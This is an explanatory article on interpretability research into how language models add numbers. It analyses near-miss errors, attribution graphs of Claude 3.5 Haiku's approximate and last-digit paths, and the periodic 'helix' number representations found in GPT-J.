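# Near-miss arithmetic errors and what they reveal about how language models calculate

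## Near-miss errors and how they are measured

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can add two numbers without a calculator or written working, but not reliably. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models for sums of random numbers between one and a hundred digits long. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code. Many wrong answers to such sums are close to the right one. These near-miss errors interest interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network computes internally, because the way an answer goes wrong may show how the network arrived at it.

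Take 36 + 59 = 95, and suppose that a model answers 94, 93, 85, 105 or 59.

- 94 has the right size. Its last digit is wrong, and so is its parity (it is even, and 95 is odd).
- 93 also has the right size and the wrong last digit, but it is odd, as it should be.
- 85 has the right last digit and is exactly ten too low. A schoolchild who adds in columns and forgets to carry gets the same answer: 6 + 9 is 15, write 5, then 3 + 5 is 8.
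- 105 has the right last digit and is exactly ten too high.
- 59 has neither the right size nor the right last digit. It is odd, but probably by accident, since 59 is one of the two numbers in the question and the model may simply have copied it. It is also 95 with the digits swapped, so even this plain failure has two possible histories.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such sums in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to two parallel paths. An approximate path estimates the size of the answer, and a last-digit path works out its units digit from the units digits of the inputs. An answer of 94 could therefore come from a sound approximate path and a faulty last-digit path, and 85 from the reverse. But 85 is not certain evidence of a faulty approximate path, because forgetting the carry produces the same answer with no approximate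 path at all.

### What happens between the question and the answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, an internal state called the residual stream. A stack of layers, a few dozen in the models discussed here, then updates this state one layer at a time. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes the state after each layer as the sum of the old state, the output of an attention step, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the state at the equals sign can hold information about both 36 and 59. The MLP transforms the information already in the state.

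After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Many experiments take the token with the highest logit as the answer. In these experiments, a near-miss error in a short sum means that a nearby number got a higher logit than the correct one.

Researchers have several ways to examine a model's internal state as it passes through the layers. One is a probe, a small classifier or regression that they train to read a quantity from that state. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) recovered the size of a written number from the internal states of Mistral-7B, with a median relative error of about 2.3% on simple artificial prompts and about 19% on scientific papers. These states therefore contain information about a number's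 rough size, but as Yuchi and colleagues point out, this does not show that the model uses it.

Another tool starts from features, which are patterns in the model's internal state that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 5". In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. They build it from a more readable stand-in for the model. The stand-in produces the same output on that prompt but may use a different mechanism, so they test the graph by changing features in the original model.

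### One token or many

How a model splits numbers into tokens determines which errors it can make. In the simplest case, the whole answer is one token. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J has a single token for every number up to 361, Pythia-6.9B up to 557 and Llama 3.1 8B up to 999. They tested the three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found accuracies of 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% respectively, which leaves 1,950 wrong answers to study in GPT-J and only 200 in Llama. (Some smaller models also make few errors. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 98.3 to 98.6% for Gemma 2 2B on three-digit sums.) When the answer is one token, the model chooses among candidates such as 94, 95, 85 and 105 in a single step, so an error in one digit of the answer can't be caused by a digit it has already written.

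Other models write one digit at a time, from the left. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models in this group, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. A model that writes 95 digit by digit has to output the 9 first, and to know that it is a 9 and not an 8, it must already have worked out that 6 + 9 carries. School addition goes from right to left, so it produces the carry before it is needed. A model that starts with a 1 is committed to an answer like 105 before it has written the units digit, and the later digits depend on the earlier ones.

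Longer numbers also cause trouble for models with three-digit tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split a number into groups of three from the left, so that 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Bie and colleagues report the same scheme for GPT-4o and GPT-5 and infer it for Claude Opus 4.1 from token counts. A digit's place value then depends on how long the number is, as *IGC* (2025) notes for Llama 3.1 8B. In 8302080 the first token stands for 830 ten-thousands, but in a nine-digit number it would stand for 830 million. Singh and Strouse put commas into the numbers, which made the groups line up from the right. With the arithmetic unchanged, accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

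### Three measures of closeness

"Close to the right answer" can mean at least three things. Write y for the right answer and ŷ for the model's.

The absolute difference is |ŷ − y|. The relative difference is |ŷ − y| / y, which is how *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) defines the relative error of a wrong product. The number of wrong digits is the number of places where the two numbers differ when lined up at the units digit, with a missing digit counted as an error. *Number Cookbook* (2024), which sets out a benchmark of basic number tasks, uses nearly the same rule and reports the share of digits that match.

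| Right answer | Model's answer | Absolute difference | Relative difference | Wrong digits | Last digit right | Parity right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 94 | 1 | 1.1% | 1 | no | no |
| 95 | 93 | 2 | 2.1% | 1 | no | yes |
| 95 | 85 | 10 | 10.5% | 1 | yes | yes |
| 95 | 105 | 10 | 10.5% | 2 | yes | yes |
| 95 | 59 | 36 | 37.9% | 2 | no | yes |
| 833 | 831 | 2 | 0.2% | 1 | no | yes |
| 833 | 633 | 200 | 24.0% | 1 | yes | yes |
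| 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 0.1% | 4 | no | no |

The measures give very different results in the last two rows. The answer 999 is only 1 away from the correct answer, 1,000, but every digit is wrong. The answer 633 is off by a quarter, with a single wrong digit. *Number Cookbook* gives a more extreme example, in which the correct answer is 31415.92653582 and the output is 425.925535321. There, 62% of the digits match, although the output is almost 99% too small.

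Some researchers prefer edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. It usually agrees with the count of wrong digits, except when the model drops a digit. If the right answer is 12345 and the model writes 1234, the edit distance is one, but all five digits are wrong when the numbers are aligned at the units digit. Neither edit distance nor numerical distance seems more natural to the models. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of numbers between 0 and 999 were, and the ratings looked like a blend of the two.

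Conclusions about near-miss errors depend on how nearness is measured. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833. They argue that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, and they call the likelier errors close in "digit space" but not in value. By edit distance, though, all four answers are equally close, because each has one wrong digit. In 633 and 823, that digit is in the hundreds or tens place rather than the units place. Levy and Geva's stronger evidence is the distribution of errors Llama 3 8B made on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors were in one digit of the answer, often not the units digit.

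"Off by one" needs the same care because it usually refers to a digit. If the thousands digit is off by one, the answer is off by 1,000.

### How close a random slip lands

A relative difference shrinks as the answer gets longer, whatever caused the error. If the first three digits of a ten-digit answer are right, the answer is within 1% of the truth even if all seven of the others are wrong. The difference is then less than 10,000,000, which is 1% of the smallest ten-digit number, 1,000,000,000.

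A procedure with no approximate path can also produce near misses by chance. Suppose it takes the correct ten-digit answer and replaces one randomly chosen digit with a random different digit. Replacing the first or second digit always changes the answer by more than 1%, while replacing any of the last seven always changes it by less. Changing the third digit by d changes the answer by d × 10,000,000, which is under 1% when the answer exceeds d × 1,000,000,000. Averaged over all answers and all values of d, this is true in about 70% of cases. The share of these random errors that land within 1% of the right answer is therefore (7 + 0.7) / 10, or 77%. The same calculation gives about 67% for seven-digit answers, 43% for four digits, 23% for three, and zero for two, where even the smallest error exceeds 1%.

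Bolton and colleagues tested small models on products of at most seven digits and found that the wrong answers of Qwen3.5-2B had a mean relative error of just 1.1%. They conclude that the wrong answers tended to have the right general magnitude, which is a fair description, and add that this fits earlier work in which number representations contain a component for approximate magnitude. It does fit, but a random slip in the tens digit of a four-digit answer also gives an average relative error of 0.9% if the answers are spread evenly. A wrong first digit gives an error of more than 10%, so the leading digits must mostly have been right. An exact procedure might also get them right, since the outermost columns in long multiplication collect the fewest partial products. A proper baseline would apply random slips to the same products and compare the two distributions of relative error, not just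 the means.

Singh and Strouse report a case where the relative difference would be misleading. When the sum had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time if the numbers were written without commas. In almost all the other cases, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Every such answer is within 1% of the correct sum, so a reader who saw only the relative difference might well think the model was estimating. But the first three digits are the answer's first token, the error is always in the next digit, and it disappears when commas realign the tokens. Singh and Strouse conclude that the model was following a systematic but flawed procedure.

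An approximate path would probably produce different errors in numbers this long. If its errors were around 2%, like those of the best probe readings of Yuchi and colleagues, an answer near 5,000,000,000 would typically be off by about 100,000,000. An error of that size changes the second digit and leaves the eight after it to chance. A ten-digit answer with one wrong digit in the middle cannot have come from such a path alone, because the other nine digits are exactly right.

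The last digit and the parity also have chance baselines. If one randomly chosen digit is wrong, the last digit is still right nine times in ten in a ten-digit answer, and half the time in a two-digit answer. Bolton and colleagues note that four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct one. A single answer of 93 instead of 95 is therefore not evidence that the model tracks parity.

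### When an error is evidence for a mechanism

A kind of error supports a mechanism only if that mechanism makes the error more likely than rival mechanisms do. Suppose that an approximate path would put every wrong ten-digit answer within 1% of the correct one, which is a generous assumption. Blind slips would put 77% of wrong answers in that range, so each such answer is only 1.3 times as probable with the path as without it. Distinguishing the two explanations would therefore take many wrong answers, and even a small mistake in the baseline would outweigh the difference between them.

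The answer 85 for 36 + 59 also has more than one possible explanation. On the two-path account, the model gets the last digit right but estimates the size of the sum as ten too low. The model could instead be running a noisy exact algorithm, meaning a procedure that would always be right if every step worked but whose steps sometimes fail at random, and have lost the carry. A third possibility is based on Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that GPT-J stores numbers partly as circular components, one of which repeats every ten and so is identical for 85, 95 and 105. The answer 105 is more useful for separating these explanations, because a lost carry cannot produce it. The tens digits add up to 8 and the carry from the units can only be 0 or 1, so a mistake in that carry alone cannot give an answer above 95. If a model overshot by ten on sums like this one as often as it undershot, lost carries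 could not be the whole explanation.

Levy and Geva argue that if a model added numbers as plain quantities, with noise in the total, its errors would form a bell curve around the right answer, and a cluster of errors of exactly 100 and 200 would be very unlikely. Such clusters are strong evidence against noise in the value alone. They help much less in deciding between separate paths and column-by-column addition with slips, since both predict misses in multiples of ten.

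## Separate paths for approximate size and last digit

The main evidence for two separate paths comes from a pair of papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues explain their method and work through 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues apply the method to a range of tasks, including the same sum. Both teams trace the sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Neither paper is about mistakes, so anyone who wants to explain near misses this way first has to work out which errors two such paths would cause.

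### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron in a language model's MLP typically responds to many unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training rewarded the transcoder for matching the MLPs' outputs and penalised it for having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

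For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the active features. They add any difference between the features' output and the MLPs' output back in as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in the original model. With those parts fixed, one feature's influence on another is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the source feature's activity and *w* is the weight of its connection to the target. This product is the strength of the edge between them, and the target's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it.

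The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the parts with the least influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar roles and name each group.

Researchers usually name features by judgement, but with addition they can check the names. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for the last digits of the two inputs appears as a regular grid of dots. The plots showed that several labels were wrong. For example, the researchers had used ordinary text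 alone to label one feature "the sum ends in 5", but the plot showed it was for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

### From 36 + 59 to 95

The prompt was "calc: 36+59=". The two papers describe slightly different groupings of the features, but the steps are the same.

| Step | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inputs | near 30; near 59 | ends in 6; ends in 9 |
| Bring an input to the equals sign | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
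| Look up the pair | something near 36 plus something near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Describe the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The numbers in the left-hand column are approximate labels for ranges, so they don't have to add up (36 and 60 make 96, not 92). Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a low-precision path from a moderate-precision one. Here, "approximate path" refers to both.

The model uses the lookup step because a feature cannot detect a sum directly from the two inputs. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, and the two numbers contribute to that total separately, say *p*(*a*) from the first and *q*(*b*) from the second. If a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the totals for both pairs are above the threshold. Together they come to *p*(1) + *q*(4) + *p*(2) + *q*(3), and the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 come to the same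 amount. At least one of those must therefore be above the threshold too, so the feature is also active for a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. To avoid this, the model first detects particular pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and all the pairs with the same result then activate one sum feature, which in effect means the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

The two paths combine at the end, where the "near 92" features raise the logits of numbers in their range and the "ends in 5" features raise the logits of numbers that end in 5. Both sets raise the logit of 95. Features for the combined result, such as "the sum ends in 95", also appear, but almost no feature represents the full answer until the last few layers. In this description, the tens digit is 9 because the total is roughly 92, so the model never has to carry a one and add 3, 5 and 1.

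Because one prompt could be a special case, Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the fixed connections between features active across the 10,000 sums. They found that most of these connections could be interpreted in the same terms. For instance, features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

### Switching off one path at a time

To test the graph on Haiku itself, the researchers set the activity of one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value and recorded the effects on later features and the answer.

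Suppressing the "ends in 6" features shut down the whole last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, including "near 92". The model then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added 9 to itself. On that explanation, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced the last digit of 6 + 6 and an answer of 92. The model instead answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such explanations with caution. Suppressing the features for the inputs' approximate sizes weakened the approximate total but left the last-digit path unchanged.

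These results are good evidence that the paths can fail independently, but weaker evidence for the details. The researchers tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and typically used the one with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also explain that the method nearly guarantees that suppressing a feature will weaken the features directly downstream of it. The real test is the effects further along, especially the change in the answer, so an answer of 98 is stronger evidence than the drop in "the sum ends in 5".

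In another intervention, suppressing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" lookup features spread the model's output over a range of 5. Suppressing the late feature for "the sum ends in 95" spread it over a wider band. Without a usable last digit, the model still placed the answer to within a few units, which is closer than a reader might expect from the label "approximate".

### Journals, star tables and the model's own account

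The features in the graph also respond to sums that aren't written out. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active, and repeatedly found an implicit addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. In a list of references, the feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

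The graph for that citation contained five recognisable features from the simple sum, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0, which again separates rough size from last digit. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" lookup features with "9 + 9" ones, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is a stronger result than the 98 in the previous experiment, because they put in a specific wrong digit and got the answer the graph predicts.

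The same features can also help with an intermediate step. The model correctly completes the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The "4 + 5" features push towards an answer of 9 by default, but other features, which represent the upcoming multiplication, cause the model to use the 9 as an input to the multiplication instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same input, lookup and sum features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition through a separate process. A model's claim that it forgot to carry is therefore poor evidence that it was adding in columns. The graph does not rule out a carry, which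 could be part of the computation that the features fail to capture.

### Which errors would two paths cause?

Neither paper derives the errors that this design would produce. The calculations below are independent of both papers and use a simplified rule: of the numbers ending in the computed last digit, the answer is the one nearest the estimate. For 36 + 59, with an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the rule picks 95, which is 3 away from the estimate, over 85, which is 7 away.

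If the last digit is right but the estimate is poor, the answer still ends in 5, so it can differ from 95 only by a multiple of ten, as 85 and 105 do. When the estimate is between 90 and 100, the answer is still 95. When the estimate is 89, the answer is 85.

If the estimate is right but the last digit is wrong, the answer is the nearest number ending in that digit, which is at most 5 away from the correct one. For example, if the last-digit path produces a 4, the answer is 94, and an 8 gives 98.

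Under the nearest-number rule, small misses such as 94 come from the last-digit path, although one might expect them to come from the approximate path. The approximate path causes errors of exactly ten, and only when its estimate is off by more than 5.

The rule also predicts what errors with a wrong last digit look like. If the right answer is 81 and the last-digit path produces a 9, the rule gives 79, which is off by 2 and has two wrong digits. A procedure that changed only the last digit would answer 89. With an accurate estimate, the rule never gives an answer that is off by 6 to 9. If a procedure replaced the last digit with a random different one, 22% of its errors would be in that range.

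#### Random noise in the estimate

How often an error of ten occurs depends on how noisy the estimate is. If the estimate's error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the last digit is always right, the answer is wrong whenever the estimate is off by more than 5. This happens with probability 2 × (1 − Φ(5/σ)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

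| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of an error of ten | Expected errors in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 124 |
| 3 | 9.6% | 956 |
| 4 | 21% | 2,113 |

The error rate rises steeply as the estimate gets noisier. An estimate with a standard deviation of 2 is accurate enough for almost 99% of sums, but one with a standard deviation of 4 fails on more than a fifth. This kind of noise is as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it, so answers that are ten too high should be as common as answers that are ten too low.

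Ameisen and colleagues report that Haiku got all 10,000 sums right. Under the rule, that would require a standard deviation below about 1.3. The output that spread over a range of 5 when they suppressed the lookup features fits this well, since five equally likely neighbouring numbers have a standard deviation of 1.4 and none of them is far enough from the middle to cause an error of ten. (The spread of a damaged model's output is only an indirect measure of how precise its estimate normally is.)

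#### An estimate from the tens digits alone

The noise in the approximate path need not be random. Suppose this path has access only to the tens digits and puts each number at the middle of its decade. It then treats 36 as 34.5 and 59 as 54.5, for a total of 89. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so the model answers 85 instead of 95. Forgetting to carry would produce the same error, but this method has no carrying step.

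This estimate is always 9 more than the sum of the two decades, while the correct answer exceeds that sum by the total of the units digits, which ranges from 0 to 18. The estimate is therefore off by 9 minus the units total. If the units digits sum to 15 or more, the estimate is at least 6 too low and the answer comes out ten too low, and if they sum to 3 or less, the estimate is at least 6 too high and the answer comes out ten too high. For 41 + 52, the estimate is 99, which is closer to 103 than to the correct answer, 93.

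Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 10 sum to 15 or more and 10 sum to 3 or less, so the method fails on 20% of pairs. Another 10% are ties, with units sums of 4 or 14. If the model resolved these at random, the failure rate would rise to 25%. The errors go in both directions equally often, as with random noise, but the units digits determine which sums fail and in which direction, so the prediction is easy to test.

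The problem disappears if the model has slightly more information, such as one number exactly and only the decade of the other. Its estimate is then never off by more than 4.5, so the nearest-number rule always gives the right answer. This is probably the best way to understand how Haiku can get a perfect score by combining such vague features, since they only have to be good enough to distinguish numbers that are ten apart.

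#### Where the simple rule could be wrong

In the model, the paths add to the logits of the candidates rather than following a nearest-number rule. A slightly more realistic version of the rule gives each candidate *n* a score of −(*n* − *m*)² / 2*s*², where *m* is the estimate and *s* is the width of its range, plus a bonus *b* if *n* ends in the computed digit. If *b* exceeds 25 / 2*s*², this always gives the same answer as the nearest-number rule, because the nearest number with the right ending is at most 5 away from the estimate.

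If the bonus *b* is small, the estimate alone can determine the answer. Suppose the estimate is 92 and the width is 2. Then 95 scores *b* − 1.1 and 92 scores 0, so the model answers 92 if *b* is below 1.1. In that case the small miss does come from the approximate path, as the common intuition holds, but only because the last-digit path was too weak to correct it.

The interventions are a rough and very small test of the rule, since they produced only two answers to a single sum. Changing the last digit to 8 made the model answer 98 rather than 88, so under the rule its estimate should have been above 93. Changing it to 1 made the model answer 91 rather than 101, so the estimate should have been below 96. The rule fits both results if the estimate was between 93 and 96, but not if it was exactly 92, because 88 is closer to 92 than 98 is. The moderate-precision features may have raised the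 estimate, or the label "near 92" may be slightly off.

### What the graphs leave unexplained

The two papers' addition graphs are all for correct answers. The researchers caused the wrong answers 98 and 91 by interfering with the model. These errors show what happens when a path fails, but not whether a path ever fails this way on its own.

Haiku got every two-digit sum right, so there were no natural errors to trace. The smaller research model in the same paper, an 18-layer network called 18L, would be a better place to look. It got 98.6% of the sums right and 140 wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of addition features in it, though less precise ones, and suggest that the lower precision may explain its lower accuracy. They don't report the wrong answers, but if all 140 were off by exactly ten, the nearest-number rule would put the standard deviation of the estimate at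 about 2. An attribution graph for even a few of these errors would be more direct evidence about near misses than anything in the two papers.

The graphs also leave out much of the computation. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and pruning removes more. Since the method freezes attention, it cannot explain why the model moves information about 36 and 59 to the equals sign. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the stand-in and the original model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew over the following layers.

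Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases. Addition is probably among the best supported of these, because the plots over all 10,000 sums establish what each feature represents. The unexplained fifth still matters a great deal for studying errors, because a model that is right 98.6% of the time fails only in unusual cases, and the cause could easily lie in the part that the features miss.

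### Evidence from open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Haiku, so independent checks have to use models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind rebuilt the method for several of these, including Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and small Llama models. In their joint account, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some components were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. Their examples mostly involve tasks other than arithmetic, such as working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

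They also warn that an attribution graph shows how a model computes one sum, not how it computes *x* + *y* in general, and that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features. Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, while attribution graphs of the same task show lookup features. Some of the apparent table of digit pairs could therefore be a product of transcoders, which favour features that are rarely active.

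*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests the method on a task for which other researchers had already worked out much of the mechanism. GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The graph contained features that promote larger numbers, but some of them promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was, unlike the neurons in the known mechanism. Others tracked whether a number was odd or even, which has no obvious use in this task.

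*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) gives a reason to trust some features more than others. It examines 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, features that closely matched a single neuron of the original model accounted for a large share of all feature activity, often more than half. These features tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different starting point. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the local behaviour of the MLP they were supposed to imitate. For the addition graphs, the obvious follow-up is to check whether features like "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" correspond to real neurons in Haiku, which only Anthropic can do.

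Reproducing the effect of an intervention is not enough to confirm a mechanism either. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) retested another result from Anthropic's papers, in which Haiku appeared to choose a rhyme before writing the line. In open models, changing certain features altered the final word as Anthropic had described, but no probe found the planned word where Anthropic had located it. Similarly, if an intervention made an open model answer 98, that would not be enough to show that the model has a "near 92" feature.

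The open model Llama 3.1 8B seems to reuse its addition mechanism much as Haiku does. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* reports that it finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) found that probes could read the individual digits of a sum almost perfectly from the deeper layers of Llama 3 8B. This result is consistent with two paths that have already merged, but it is equally consistent with column-by-column addition.

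*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents the most direct challenge to the approximate path. It also finds a separate circuit for the units digit, but it finds circuits for the other digits too. In 347 + 231, separate groups of MLP neurons produce the results of 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. If a model works this way, an answer that is off by exactly ten could come from a mistake in the tens circuit, without any estimate of the total. However, that example has no carry. In 36 + 59, the tens circuit would need some information about the units, which a rough estimate of the total could supply.

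## Numbers stored as periodic components, and errors of ten

The attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku contain a feature for "the sum ends in 5". In open models, researchers have found much the same information stored as the position of a point on a circle. One of GPT-J's circles has a period of ten, so 85 and 95 fall on the same point, and the model has to use other information to tell them apart. When that fails, the answer is off by exactly ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the most detailed version of this account and also counted the errors.

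### The generalized helix

They gave GPT-J, a model from 2021 with six billion parameters, the numbers from 0 to 360. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different periods, to the model's states after its first layer. The clearest short waves had periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100 the states also had a component that grew in a nearly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore proposed that the state for a number *a* is approximately

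*h*(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

The bracket holds nine quantities: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C*, which they fitted by linear regression, turns these quantities into a full internal state. A formula with one circle and one line would trace an ordinary helix, since the point would move along the line as it went round the circle. They call this one a generalized helix because it has four circles that share a line.

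| Number | Place on circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| 94 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 94 |
| 85 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 85 |
| 105 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The three short-period circles distinguish 95 from 94, but only the period-100 circle and the line distinguish 95 from 85 or 105.

The list of periods depends partly on judgement. Kantamneni and Tegmark distrusted the long waves in their analysis, and chose 100 because the wave of that period was strong and because people write numbers in base ten. The wave of period 2 disappears from the analysis if the range of numbers includes 361. The main direction of variation also jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J stores three-digit numbers differently. Of the 10,000 sums in their test, 4,950 have three-digit answers.

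To test whether the model uses the helix, they applied activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to see the effect. They ran the model on a sum *a* + *b*, then on a sum with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the state for the first number with the helix's approximation of the state for *a*. If the helix holds the information the model uses, the logit of the original answer should rise. At the best layer, copying the complete state raised it by 8.34 and copying the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The four circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

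This is strong evidence that GPT-J adds with these components, but not that the helix captures everything the model represents about numbers. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, nine directions found by principal component analysis did better than the helix. Leaving out the line makes little difference to addition, so the circle of 100 probably carries most of the information about rough size. The patching experiments used only sums that the model gets right, so they don't show what the helix looks like when the model makes an error.

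### The Clock algorithm

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds two numbers in four steps:

1. It represents *a* and *b* as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for *a* + *b*, with some help from attention.
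4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads turn that helix into logits for the possible answers.

They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks that learned addition on a circle, because it adds two numbers by adding their angles. On the circle of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the 6 of 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 of 59 is at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, and 180 degrees is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, 36 is at 129.6 degrees and 59 is at 212.4. Their sum is 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neither calculation carries a one. On the circle of 10, the full turn removes the extra ten. The circle of 100 needs no carry because 36 and 59 are added as whole numbers, not digit by digit.

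The evidence for the third step is partly indirect. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 look more and more like the helix for the sum, and that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to solve 80% of the prompts. The inputs to most of these neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. How the MLPs combine two angles remains unclear. An identity such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* would work, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation in the model.

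The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. In patching experiments, the helix for the first number works in Llama too, but the helix for the sum has a weaker effect than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because its MLPs, unlike GPT-J's, multiply two signals together.

### Why a straight line is too imprecise

A model could in principle store numbers along a line and add them as lengths. To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99, which accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). They then added the positions of pairs of numbers on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself scored above 80%.

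A fit that leaves only 0.3% of the variance unexplained can still produce mostly wrong sums. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9. If the unexplained variance is noise in each number's position, that noise has a standard deviation of 28.9 × √0.003, or about 1.6. The noise in the sum of two numbers would then have a standard deviation of about 2.2. The answer is right only if the total lands within half a unit of the true sum, which would happen 18% of the time.

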